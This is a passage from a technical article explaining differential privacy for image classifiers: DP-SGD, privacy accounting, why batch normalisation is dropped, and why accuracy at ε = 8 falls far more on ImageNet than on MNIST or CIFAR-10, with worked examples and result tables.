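# Differential Privacy in Deep Vision Models: Why Privacy Budgets That Work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 Fail on ImageNet

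## What do epsilon and DP-SGD mean?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding one record to a dataset, or removing one, only slightly changes the probability of any result computed from it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for queries on databases of personal information. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to training neural networks, because a trained network can leak details of its training data. For a vision model, the records are the training images, the computation is the whole training run, and the result is the network's weights. Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), measure the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Together they make up the run's privacy budget. The usual way to meet a budget is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits how much any one image can change the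 weights and then adds random noise.

The same ε goes with very different accuracy on different datasets. At ε = 8, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, trained a small network to read the handwritten digits of MNIST with 97% accuracy, against 98.3% without privacy. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 81.4% at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, with a type of network that passes 95% when nobody adds noise. On ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds of object, they got 32.4%, again at ε = 8. The same network without privacy gets 76.8%. (These figures, like all accuracies below, are top-1: the share of test images for which the network's single best guess is right.)

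A privacy budget can be "safe" in two senses. It is safe for privacy if it limits what anyone can learn about a single training image, which depends only on ε and δ, whatever the images show. Whether it is also safe for accuracy, meaning that the network still works after training, depends heavily on the dataset.

### The guarantee

Call the training procedure A. It has to be random, since a procedure with no randomness would turn one dataset into exactly one network, and anyone who could rerun it could check whether a given image was in the data. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they are identical except for one image which is in one of them and missing from the other. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outcomes,

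$$\Pr[A(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in E] + \delta .$$

The chance that training on D produces a network in E is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance that training on D′ does, plus δ. E can be any set of networks, such as every network that labels a certain photograph "cat" or every network that an attacker's detector flags. The same limit holds with D and D′ swapped.

Suppose an attacker's test for whether your photograph was in the training set comes back positive for 1% of the networks trained without it. Ignoring δ, at ε = 0.1 the test can come back positive for at most 1.11% of the networks trained with it, since $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7%. At ε = 8 the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the limit is far looser. At ε = 0 the two rates would have to be equal, so the network could not depend on the images and would learn nothing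 from them.

The δ allows for rare failures, and it has to be tiny because of the worst case. A procedure that publishes each record with probability δ satisfies the definition, yet on average it exposes δN records out of N. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeats the usual advice to keep δ well below 1/N. Image-classification papers often use values closer to 1/N. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, δN is 0.5; for the ImageNet result above, at δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, it is about 1. However, the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, because for any smaller δ the guarantee still holds with some larger ε. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) accordingly treats a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, rather than a single pair, as the accurate description of a training run.

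Papers define neighbouring datasets in different ways, which matters when comparing their ε values. Some let the datasets differ by replacing one record, others by adding or removing one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a given ε under the replacement rule is roughly twice as strong a guarantee, as Ponomareva and colleagues point out. Abadi's group and De's group both use the add-or-remove rule.

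The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as a record. In work on these benchmarks, a record is one image, not one person, and one person may have several images in a dataset. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, holds 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, about three and a half each. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as a more realistic test. A guarantee for single images implies a weaker one for groups of k images, with ε growing k-fold and δ growing even faster. In a worked case from Ponomareva and colleagues, someone who contributes 20 examples to a run with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ has a guarantee of only ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

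The guarantee covers the training run and everything that anyone later does with the result. Any function of the weights satisfies the same inequality as the weights themselves, provided that it does not use the private images again. This is called the post-processing property. The owner can publish the network, prune it, round its weights to save memory or answer a billion queries with it without changing ε. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training algorithm, has the weights and has unlimited computing power. Abadi and colleagues even allow the attacker to control every training image except the one being protected. For DP-SGD, the guarantee also covers every intermediate version of the network, because the analysis assumes that the attacker sees them all.

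The proviso about looking again matters in practice because researchers normally try many settings, such as learning rates, before the run they report, and each trial on the private images reveals a little. De and colleagues tuned on images held out from the private training set and say that their ε leaves out the privacy loss from tuning. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend tuning on similar public data where possible, and otherwise stating exactly which uses of the data the reported ε includes. Strictly, then, the ε = 8 in the opening figures covers the final training run but not the earlier tuning.

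The inequality limits only the difference that one record makes, so a private network can still learn facts about the world. If it learns from X-rays that a certain shadow means pneumonia, it may reveal something about a patient who was never in the data.

### One step of DP-SGD

A network's behaviour depends on its d weights. For each training image, a loss function scores how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient of the loss is a list of d numbers giving the direction of weight change that would increase the loss fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients over a batch of images, moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times.

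One could imagine training normally and adding noise to the finished weights. The trouble, as Abadi and colleagues explain, is that nobody has a useful bound on how much the final weights of a deep network depend on one image, and noise big enough for the worst case would wreck the model. So DP-SGD puts the noise inside the training loop, where a bound is easy to enforce. Each step goes like this:

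1. Draw a batch at random. Each of the N images enters with probability q = B/N, independently of the others, so the batch holds about B images but not exactly B.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each image in the batch.
3. Clip. If an image's gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. Leave shorter gradients alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
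5. Add Gaussian noise to the sum, with a fresh draw for each of the d coordinates and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weights.

With $g_i$ for the gradient of image i, $w$ for the weights, α for the learning rate and ξ for a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the step is

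$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \frac{\alpha}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \cdot \min\!\left\{1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right\} + \sigma C\,\xi\right).$$

In a toy example, a network with two weights trains on a batch of three images, with C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Image | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) |

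The clipped gradients add up to (−0.7, 1.2). DP-SGD then adds random noise with standard deviation 1 to each coordinate. If the noise is (0.5, −0.9), the noisy sum is (−0.2, 0.3), and dividing by 3 gives about (−0.07, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.5, weights that started at (1, 1) move to about (1.03, 0.95).

Removing image 1 from the batch shifts the clipped sum by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. No image can shift the sum by more than this, because C is 1. Even if image 1 had a gradient of (300, 400), clipping would reduce it to (0.6, 0.8). Because the limit applies to every possible image, noise on the scale of σC obscures whether any one image was in the batch. Without clipping, an image could shift the sum by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would be guaranteed to hide it.

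In this example, the three gradients add up to (0.7, 4.4) before clipping and (−0.7, 1.2) after. Clipping flipped the sign of the first coordinate because it removed four fifths of image 1's gradient and none of image 2's. The noise then reduced the second coordinate from 1.2 to 0.3. If the batch held 3,000 images with the same mix of gradients, the clipped sum would be (−700, 1,200) and the noise would still have standard deviation 1, so the noise would hardly matter, but the first coordinate would still have the wrong sign. A larger batch reduces the relative effect of the noise but not the distortion from clipping. It also weakens privacy, because each image then takes part in more of the steps.

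DP-SGD is slower than ordinary training because it needs the length of each example's gradient, while standard software adds up a batch's gradients without storing each one. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (Kurakin, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports that, even after extensive work on speed, one pass over ImageNet with a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) on eight graphics processors took 555 seconds, compared with 276 seconds without privacy.

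### Sampling, composition and the accountant

The random draw in step 1 saves computing time and also strengthens privacy, especially when each step is already fairly private. If q is 0.01, a given image is absent from about 99 steps in 100 and contributes nothing to them, and the attacker does not know which steps those are. Suppose that one noisy step would be ε = 1 private for an image certain to be in the batch, and ignore δ. With sampling, the chance of any outcome is a mixture, 99% of it identical to the chance without the image and 1% of it up to $e^1$ ≈ 2.72 times larger. The ratio is at most 0.99 + 0.01 × 2.72 ≈ 1.017, which corresponds to ε ≈ 0.017, about 59 times smaller than without sampling. If the step were only ε = 5 private to begin with, the same calculation would give ε ≈ 0.91, a reduction of less than sixfold.

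The argument needs real random sampling, but most training code shuffles the dataset and works through it batch by batch, so every image appears exactly once per pass. Shuffling also gives some protection, but its known guarantees are weaker. Abadi and colleagues themselves shuffled for efficiency and analyzed privacy as if they had sampled randomly. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice common but inaccurate and ask people at least to disclose it.

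Every training step reads the private images again and so releases a little more information about them. Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the ε of a whole run is at most the sum of the ε's of its steps, and likewise for δ. For 10,000 steps at ε = 0.017 each, that gives ε = 170, which is essentially no protection. But this bound is far too pessimistic. The noisy gradient from any one step is slightly more likely either with a given image in the training data or without it, and the logarithm of the ratio of those two likelihoods is called the privacy loss. It is positive after some steps and negative after others, so much of it cancels over a long run. The total therefore grows more like the square root of the number of steps than like the number itself.

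A privacy accountant is a program that calculates the total ε of a training run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps S and the chosen δ. One of the main contributions of Abadi and colleagues was a much better accountant, which tracks the moments of the privacy loss (its average, its spread and so on) because these add up from step to step. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier method gave ε = 9.34 after 10,000 steps, and theirs gave 1.26. After 40,000 steps the figures were 24.22 and 2.55, so four times as many steps only roughly doubled ε under the new accountant.

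Only the proof improved between ε = 9.34 and ε = 1.26; the noise and the resulting network would be the same in both cases. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore warn that a tighter accountant can make an old method look better than it did before, and they ask authors to name the accountant they used. Later accountants have lowered ε further, though the gains are smaller over long runs. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues with a million training examples, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, an older kind of accountant gives ε = 4.95 after 100 passes through the data, and a newer one gives 4.62.

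In practice, people fix the budget first, say ε = 8, and use the accountant to choose σ, B and S that fit inside it. An ordinary training run can continue as long as the network is improving, but a private one has to stop when the budget is used up. Fitting more steps into the same budget requires more noise at every step.

The accountant does not use the number of classes, the image size, the number of weights or the difficulty of the task. C cancels out because the noise scales with it. The dataset affects the calculation only through N, which is part of q. An ε of 8 is therefore the same guarantee on MNIST and on ImageNet, and it does not indicate how accurate the model will be.

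### No batch normalisation

The clipping argument assumes that each image's gradient depends only on that image and the current weights. Batch normalisation, which nearly every standard image network used until recently, breaks this assumption. During training, it rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance across the batch, so each image's gradient also depends on all the other images in the batch.

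In the toy example, suppose that images 1, 2 and 3 passed through a batch normalisation layer. Removing image 1 would delete its own clipped gradient, of length up to C, and would also change the gradients of images 2 and 3. In the worst case, each of those could flip from a vector of length C to its opposite, a change of 2C, so the sum could move by 5C instead of C. With thousands of images in a batch, the worst case is thousands of times C, and noise of size σC is no longer guaranteed to hide whether an image was included. The layer also leaks information by storing running averages of its batch statistics in the finished network without adding noise to them.

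Researchers can make batch normalisation compatible with DP-SGD by clipping and noising its statistics, which uses part of the privacy budget, or by computing them on public images. Most instead replace it, commonly with group normalisation, which splits the channels of a single image's internal signals into groups and rescales each group using that image's own values. Images in the batch then have no influence on one another, so the privacy proof holds. Layer normalisation and weight normalisation are acceptable for the same reason.

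The choice of normalisation makes a large difference to accuracy. De and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. It classified 50.8% of held-out images correctly when they removed batch normalisation without replacing it, and 66.3% when they used group normalisation instead. For ImageNet they used a network designed to train well without batch normalisation.

### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

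Mokhtari and colleagues list these three as the most common benchmarks for private image classification.

| Dataset | Training images | What they are | Classes | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | handwritten digits, grey, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | about 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | colour photographs of ships, cats, dogs and the like, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet | about 1.28 million | colour photographs, usually resized to around 224 × 224 pixels | 1,000 | about 1,280 |

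The benchmark datasets are not especially sensitive. Researchers use them as stand-ins for sensitive data because they know very well what ordinary training achieves on them, but findings on photographs of ships and dogs may not carry over to medical scans. Mokhtari's group still recommends CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for measuring progress in private training from scratch, meaning from random starting weights with no outside data, and proposes that everyone report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8.

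Judged by privacy accounting alone, ImageNet should be easier than CIFAR-10. De and colleagues used batches of 16,384 images for both their 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and their 32.4% on ImageNet. Each batch was about a third of the CIFAR-10 training set but only about 1.3% of the 1.27 million ImageNet images they trained on after setting aside 10,000 for tuning. Each ImageNet image was therefore used in a far smaller share of the steps, so sampling gave it much more privacy protection.

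## How far does accuracy fall from MNIST to ImageNet?

Accuracy falls most on ImageNet, even though sampling gives it extra privacy protection. At ε = 8, private training from scratch lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point on MNIST, about 14 on CIFAR-10 and almost 38 in the best published ImageNet result.

De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet in 2022. *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2023) raised this to 39.2% with the same network and privacy budget. Two later papers changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and reported slightly lower accuracy. *DiSK* (2024) reports 36.9% for a small vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) reports 38.1% for a 16-layer network.

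Every row below uses ε = 8. WRN-40-4 is a Wide ResNet with 40 layers and four times the usual width, and NF-ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network without normalisation layers. A dash means the paper does not report a non-private accuracy alongside the private one.

| Dataset | Source | Network | δ | Private | Non-private | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Abadi and colleagues, 2016 | one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 10⁻⁵ | 97% | 98.3% | 1.3 |
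| CIFAR-10, partly pre-trained | Abadi and colleagues, 2016 | small convolutional network | 10⁻⁵ | 73% | about 80% | about 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | De and colleagues, 2022 | WRN-40-4 | 10⁻⁵ | 81.4% | over 95% | about 14 |
| ImageNet | De and colleagues, 2022 | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 32.4% | 76.8% | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | Sander and colleagues, 2023 | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 39.2% | 76.8% | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | *DiSK*, 2024 | small vision transformer | about 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.9% | – | – |
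| ImageNet | Hudişteanu and colleagues, 2025 | WRN-16-4 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.1% | – | – |

The MNIST network keeps about 99% of its non-private accuracy, the CIFAR-10 network about 86%, and the two NF-ResNet-50 runs on ImageNet 42% and 51%. Errors, however, grow by a larger factor on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 error rate rises from under 5% to 18.6%, nearly four times as high, while the error rate in the best ImageNet run rises from 23.2% to 60.8%, or 2.6 times as high. This ratio understates the loss on ImageNet because the non-private network already gets almost a quarter of the test images wrong, so even a network that failed on every image would make only 4.3 times as many errors.

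The private ImageNet networks still learned to classify images. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand tries, so the network with 32.4% accuracy did more than 300 times better than chance. Its five best guesses included the correct label for 55.8% of the test images.

### Which rows are comparable

The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two NF-ResNet-50 rows. The network, ε and δ are the same, so nearly all of the 6.8 points between them come from how each group trained. (The accountants differ slightly, and the one that Sander and colleagues used gives slightly smaller ε values than the older method.)

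The 73% on CIFAR-10 from 2016 is not comparable with the other results, although people often quote them together. Abadi and colleagues treated CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, as public and trained a network on it without differential privacy. They kept its convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns such as edges and textures, and trained only the later layers on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. This pretraining helped a lot at tight budgets. At ε = 2 they got 67%, slightly more than the 65.9% that De and colleagues got from scratch six years later with a far deeper network.

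The loss in that row also depends on the choice of non-private baseline. The network reached about 80% without privacy when its convolutional layers were taken from CIFAR-100, which makes the loss 7 points. The same architecture gets about 86% when trained without privacy entirely on CIFAR-10, which makes it 13. The "over 95%" for WRN-40-4 comes from the original, non-private work on Wide ResNets, where the network had batch normalisation. DP-SGD does not allow batch normalisation, so part of the 14-point loss comes from removing it.

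The MNIST row is out of date and understates later results. *Not all noise is accounted equally* (2021) reports 98.1% at ε = 2.93 and 97.0% at ε = 0.98, which matches the 2016 accuracy with about an eighth of the ε. MNIST is close to solved under differential privacy, at least by the standards of this table.

Reported accuracy can differ widely even when two papers use the same dataset, network and privacy budget. De and colleagues trained a WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and got 79.5%. Hudişteanu and colleagues got 71.0% with the same network and budget when they ran plain DP-SGD as a baseline for their own optimiser. The 8.5-point gap must come from the training recipe. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) lists from-scratch results from several papers side by side and calls the comparison "contextual rather than controlled" for this sort of reason.

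The same ε can describe different guarantees. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, 26 points above De and colleagues, but its guarantee covers only the images and not their labels. Ordinary DP-SGD treats an image and its label as one record, and the noise has to hide both, so I would not compare the two results directly.

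### The first attempt on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues published the first study of DP-SGD on ImageNet in February 2022, two months before the 32.4% result. Part of the study tests the effect of simply replacing ordinary training with DP-SGD in a standard image network.

They trained a ResNet-18 with group normalisation, using batches of 1,024 images, a clipping norm of C = 1 and ten passes through the data, or about 12,500 steps. For each of eight noise multipliers, they tried six learning rates between 1 and 40 and kept the best result, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the results. Without privacy, the same network reached 58.7% accuracy in ten passes and 70.8% in ninety.

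| Noise multiplier σ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 4.6 | 3.7% |
| 0.42 | 13.2 | 6.9% |
| 0.28 | 71 | 11.3% |
| 0.028 | about 10⁷ | 45.7% |
| 0.0028 | 10⁹ | 55.4% |
| 0.00028 | 10¹¹ | 56.0% |
| 0.000028 | 10¹³ | 56.3% |
| 0.0000028 | 10¹⁵ | 56.4% |

In the first three rows, ε is low enough that people might publish it, but the network is too inaccurate to be useful. Halving the noise from 0.56 to 0.28 triples the accuracy, but only to 11.3%, and raises ε from 4.6 to 71. A larger ResNet-50 did even worse in all three rows. The next run, with a tenth of the noise, reached 45.7% accuracy, but its ε was about ten million.

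Nobody ran the settings in between, so the exact ε at which this network passes 40% is unknown. The exact value hardly matters for privacy. In the earlier example, an attacker's test comes back positive for 1% of the networks trained without your photograph. At ε = 4.6, the guarantee already allows it to come back positive for up to about 99% of the networks trained with the photograph. At ε = 71, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7 × 10³⁰, and at ε = 10⁷ it has more than four million digits. A real attacker might still learn little from such a network, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

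The noise is almost zero in the last few rows. Each tenfold cut in σ multiplies ε by about a hundred, and each cut after the first adds less than a point of accuracy. Accuracy levels off about two points below the 58.7% of ordinary training. Clipping probably causes most of the remaining gap, since it still applies however small the noise gets.

The later results show that the collapse in the first rows is due at least partly to the training recipe, not only to ImageNet. At ε = 8, the ResNet-18 set-up would presumably have reached between 3.7% and 6.9% accuracy. De and colleagues reached 32.4% at that budget, roughly five to nine times as much, with batches sixteen times larger and hundreds of times as much GPU time. The near-zero figures therefore reflect conventional private training with far less compute, not the limit of what DP-SGD can do on ImageNet.

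Kurakin and colleagues also report a much higher accuracy, 47.9% at ε = 10, but that network was pretrained on a public dataset of photographs of places.

### Small datasets pay too

At ε = 8, private training loses little accuracy on small benchmarks and much more on ImageNet, but ε = 8 is a loose budget, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls quickly as the budget tightens. De and colleagues trained two Wide ResNets from scratch at six budgets, tuning the learning rate and the noise separately for each, and reported the median of five runs.

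| ε | WRN-16-4 | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 81.4% |

With the better network at each ε, accuracy falls from 81.4% at ε = 8 to 73.5% at 4, 65.9% at 2 and 56.8% at 1. Each halving of ε lowers accuracy by about 8 or 9 points. Repeated runs differed by less than one point, so random seeds don't explain the trend.

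At ε = 1, CIFAR-10 accuracy is more than 38 percentage points below that of the non-private network, about the same loss as the best ImageNet run at ε = 8. The CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 43% of its test images. In the table, ε = 1 is also the first budget at which the guarantee substantially limits the attacker's test.

At strict privacy budgets, an earlier model by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh beat both Wide ResNets. De and colleagues list its accuracy as 60.3% at ε = 1 and 67.2% at ε = 2. It used fixed, hand-designed image filters, so it had less to learn from noisy gradients. This design also limits its accuracy, which is only about 71% even without privacy.

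Accuracy falls far less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 as the privacy budget shrinks. The simple network of Abadi and colleagues had 97% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Cutting the budget sixteenfold lowered accuracy by 7 points, which is less than the drop on CIFAR-10 when ε goes from 8 to 4.

There is much less evidence for ImageNet below ε = 8, because the runs with the best accuracy all used ε = 8. The exception is *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026), which trained an NF-ResNet-50 from scratch at two budgets. Plain DP-SGD reached 24.6% accuracy at ε = 8 and 18.5% at ε = 4, while the paper's own optimiser reached 27.3% and 21.0%. These drops of about 6 points are smaller than the 8-point drop on CIFAR-10, but they amount to about a quarter of the ImageNet network's accuracy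 at ε = 8, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10.

Two budgets from one paper are weak evidence for how quickly accuracy falls as the budget tightens. I still expect a strict budget to reduce accuracy on ImageNet severely, because accuracy already starts so low.

### Where the record stands

As of December 2026, the 39.2% reported by Sander and colleagues appears to be the highest published accuracy for a model trained from scratch on ImageNet at ε = 8. Hudişteanu and colleagues still called it the state of the art in November 2025, and the 2026 runs by Shanmugam and colleagues reached much lower accuracy.

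Shanmugam and colleagues credit *DiSK* with the best reported from-scratch result on ImageNet, but a higher accuracy, 39.2%, was published the year before *DiSK*. The claim comes from *DiSK* itself, which compares its 36.89% with 33.56% for the method of De and colleagues and omits the 39.2% result.

*DiSK* also reports about 40%, which would be a record for test accuracy, but it is a validation accuracy. The fair comparison with 39.2% is its test accuracy of 36.89%. ImageNet researchers commonly use the official validation set as their test set. De and colleagues did this, so their own validation set was training images they had set aside for tuning. Such images seem to be easier, since the updated code for their method gets 36.35% on validation images and 33.56% on test images, about the same gap as in *DiSK*.

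The public leaderboard does not help much, because its only entry for ImageNet without public data is the 32.4% from 2022. Mokhtari and colleagues set it up so that newcomers could find the latest results without a broad knowledge of the literature, and anyone can submit a check of an entry's accuracy and privacy proof.

I don't think the ranking at the top should carry much weight. The method behind the 32.4% has at least three published test accuracies. De and colleagues reported 32.4% after what they describe as a very limited search over settings, with a single random seed. Sander and colleagues got 30.2% when they reran it, and the updated code gives 33.56%. These results for nominally the same method differ by more than 3 points, while the top two results, 39.2% and 38.1%, differ by about 1 point. The top two also use different networks, and the 38.1% comes from the smaller WRN-16-4,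 with little tuning.

The same spread affects the size of the 2023 advance. Sander and colleagues report a gain of 9 points over the previous best, measured against their own rerun of it. Measured against the published 32.4%, the gain is 6.8 points.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also risen slightly. Soon after the 81.4% result appeared, Helena Klause and colleagues combined the techniques behind it with their own method of rescaling signals inside the network and reached 82.5% at ε = 8. Other researchers have since started from weights trained on synthetic images generated by a random process, and Mokhtari and colleagues report that this beats the from-scratch networks of De and colleagues. Such networks have seen no outside photographs, but they don't start from random weights, so whether they count as trained from scratch depends on the definition.

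Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 6.9% at ε = 13.2 to 32.4% at ε = 8 within a few months in 2022, then to 39.2% in 2023. No optimiser tried on ImageNet since then has exceeded 39.2%.

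## How does a privacy budget set the amount of noise?

At ε = 8, each weight of the ImageNet network receives about five times less noise per training step than each weight of the CIFAR-10 network, so more noise per weight does not explain the poor ImageNet results. The comparison requires only the batch size B, the number of images N, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps S. Sander and colleagues found a rule for estimating ε by hand from these four numbers and δ.

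### One image against the noise

Suppose a network has a single weight, and an attacker wants to know whether one particular image was in the training set. The derivation assumes that the image's gradient always has the maximum length C and points the same way, because this makes the image easiest to detect.

The image adds C/B to the averaged gradient whenever it is in a batch. It is in a fraction q = B/N of the batches, so it adds C/N per step on average. The signal is the total it adds over the run, which averages SC/N.

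The noise in each step has standard deviation σC/B. The draws are independent and partly cancel, so their variances add up rather than their standard deviations. After S steps the variance is Sσ²C²/B², which makes the standard deviation √S · σC/B. Dividing the signal by the noise gives

$$\frac{SC/N}{\sqrt{S}\,\sigma C/B} \;=\; \frac{q\sqrt{S}}{\sigma}.$$

The clipping norm cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio because it scales both the signal and the noise. Over S steps, the signal grows in proportion to S and the noise only in proportion to √S, so every extra step makes the image easier to detect. In a network with millions of weights, the same calculation applies along the direction of the image's gradient, because the noise in all other directions carries no information about the image.

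Sander and colleagues divide this ratio by √2, which makes later formulas tidier, and call the result the signal-to-noise ratio η:

$$\eta = \frac{q\sqrt{S}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \eta^2 = \frac{q^2 S}{2\sigma^2}.$$

To get from η to ε, recall the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much likelier a result is with the image than without it. If the noise is large, the attacker is in effect comparing two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie q√S/σ standard deviations apart. The privacy loss is then itself bell-shaped, with an average of η² and a standard deviation of η√2. The guarantee allows the loss to exceed ε only with a probability of about δ, and a bell-shaped variable exceeds its average by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard deviations with a probability below δ. So

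$$\varepsilon \;\approx\; \eta^2 + \eta\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)} \;=\; \eta^2 + 2\eta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The first term is the average loss, and the second allows for losses well above the average. At common budgets the second term is much larger, so ε is roughly proportional to η. Doubling the noise multiplier therefore roughly halves ε, and quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles it.

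Sander and colleagues reached the same formula through Rényi differential privacy, a version of the guarantee that many privacy accounting methods use because the privacy losses of successive steps add up. It measures the loss of a step at a chosen order λ, a number above 1. They observed that when σ is above 2, the loss per step is very nearly λq²/(2σ²), so the total over S steps is λη². Converting this to an ordinary ε adds ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1), and choosing the λ that minimizes the sum gives the formula above.

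Under this rule, doubling q while dividing S by four leaves η unchanged, so ε should barely change. In two ImageNet runs with σ = 2.5, the accountant gave ε = 7.97 for 72,000 steps with batches of 16,384, and ε = 8.00 for 18,000 steps with batches of 32,768. The rule is only an approximation, so a published ε should come from an accountant.

### Two recipes worked by hand

Sander and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 recipe below, which is almost identical to the one De and colleagues used to reach 79.5% accuracy with a WRN-16-4. De and colleagues also designed the ImageNet recipe, which reached 32.4% accuracy. Its number of steps is rounded here.

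| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images N | 50,000 | about 1.28 million |
| Batch size B | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Sampling rate q | 0.082 | 0.0128 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 3 | 2.5 |
| Steps S | 2,500 | 72,000 |
| Average uses of each image, qS | 205 | about 920 |
| δ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| η | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ε by the rule | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| ε by the accountant | 7.1 | 7.97 |
| Noise per weight per step, σ/B | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

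For CIFAR-10, √S is 50, so q√S is 4.10. Dividing by σ√2 = 4.24 gives η ≈ 0.97 and η² ≈ 0.93. With δ = 1/N, ln(1/δ) is 10.8 and its square root is 3.29. The rule then gives ε ≈ 0.93 + 2 × 0.97 × 3.29 ≈ 7.3.

For ImageNet, √S is 268, q√S is 3.43 and σ√2 is 3.54, which again gives η ≈ 0.97. The square root of ln(1/δ) is 3.75, so ε ≈ 0.94 + 2 × 0.97 × 3.75 ≈ 8.2. The two runs have the same signal-to-noise ratio, and the ImageNet ε is higher only because its δ is smaller.

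De and colleagues report ε = 8.0 for their version of the CIFAR-10 recipe, which has 2,468 steps instead of 2,500. They used an older accountant and a stricter δ of 10⁻⁵, for which the rule gives ε = 7.4. Errors of this size are normal for the rule and far too small to affect the comparison with ImageNet.

The last row of the table gives the standard deviation of the noise that each weight receives in one step, after division by the batch size and with C = 1. (Both groups used C = 1, and both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet recipes from De and colleagues have a learning rate of 4.) The noise is 4.8 times smaller on ImageNet. Rearranging the definition of η shows why:

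$$\frac{\sigma}{B} \;=\; \frac{\sqrt{S}}{\eta\sqrt{2}\;N}.$$

At a given η, the noise per step is inversely proportional to the number of images and proportional to the square root of the number of steps. ImageNet has about 26 times as many images, which reduces the noise by a factor of 26, but the recipe also takes 29 times as many steps, which raises it by a factor of 5.4.

Over a whole run, the noise added to each weight accumulates to a standard deviation of 0.037 on CIFAR-10 and 0.041 on ImageNet, before multiplying by the learning rate. ImageNet training adds five times less noise than CIFAR-10 training at each step, but about the same amount in total. The 12% difference in the total cannot explain why the CIFAR-10 network loses 14 points of accuracy and the ImageNet network loses 44.

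The comparison treats one weight at a time, but the length of the whole noise vector grows with the size of the network. It also measures the noise against the clipping norm, but learning depends on the size of the noise relative to the part of the gradient that the images in a batch have in common. That part could be much smaller for a thousand classes than for ten.

### The privacy wall

Under this rule, halving both the batch size and σ leaves η unchanged, so ε should also stay the same while training takes half the computation. This does not work indefinitely, which is why batches as large as 16,384 images are still needed.

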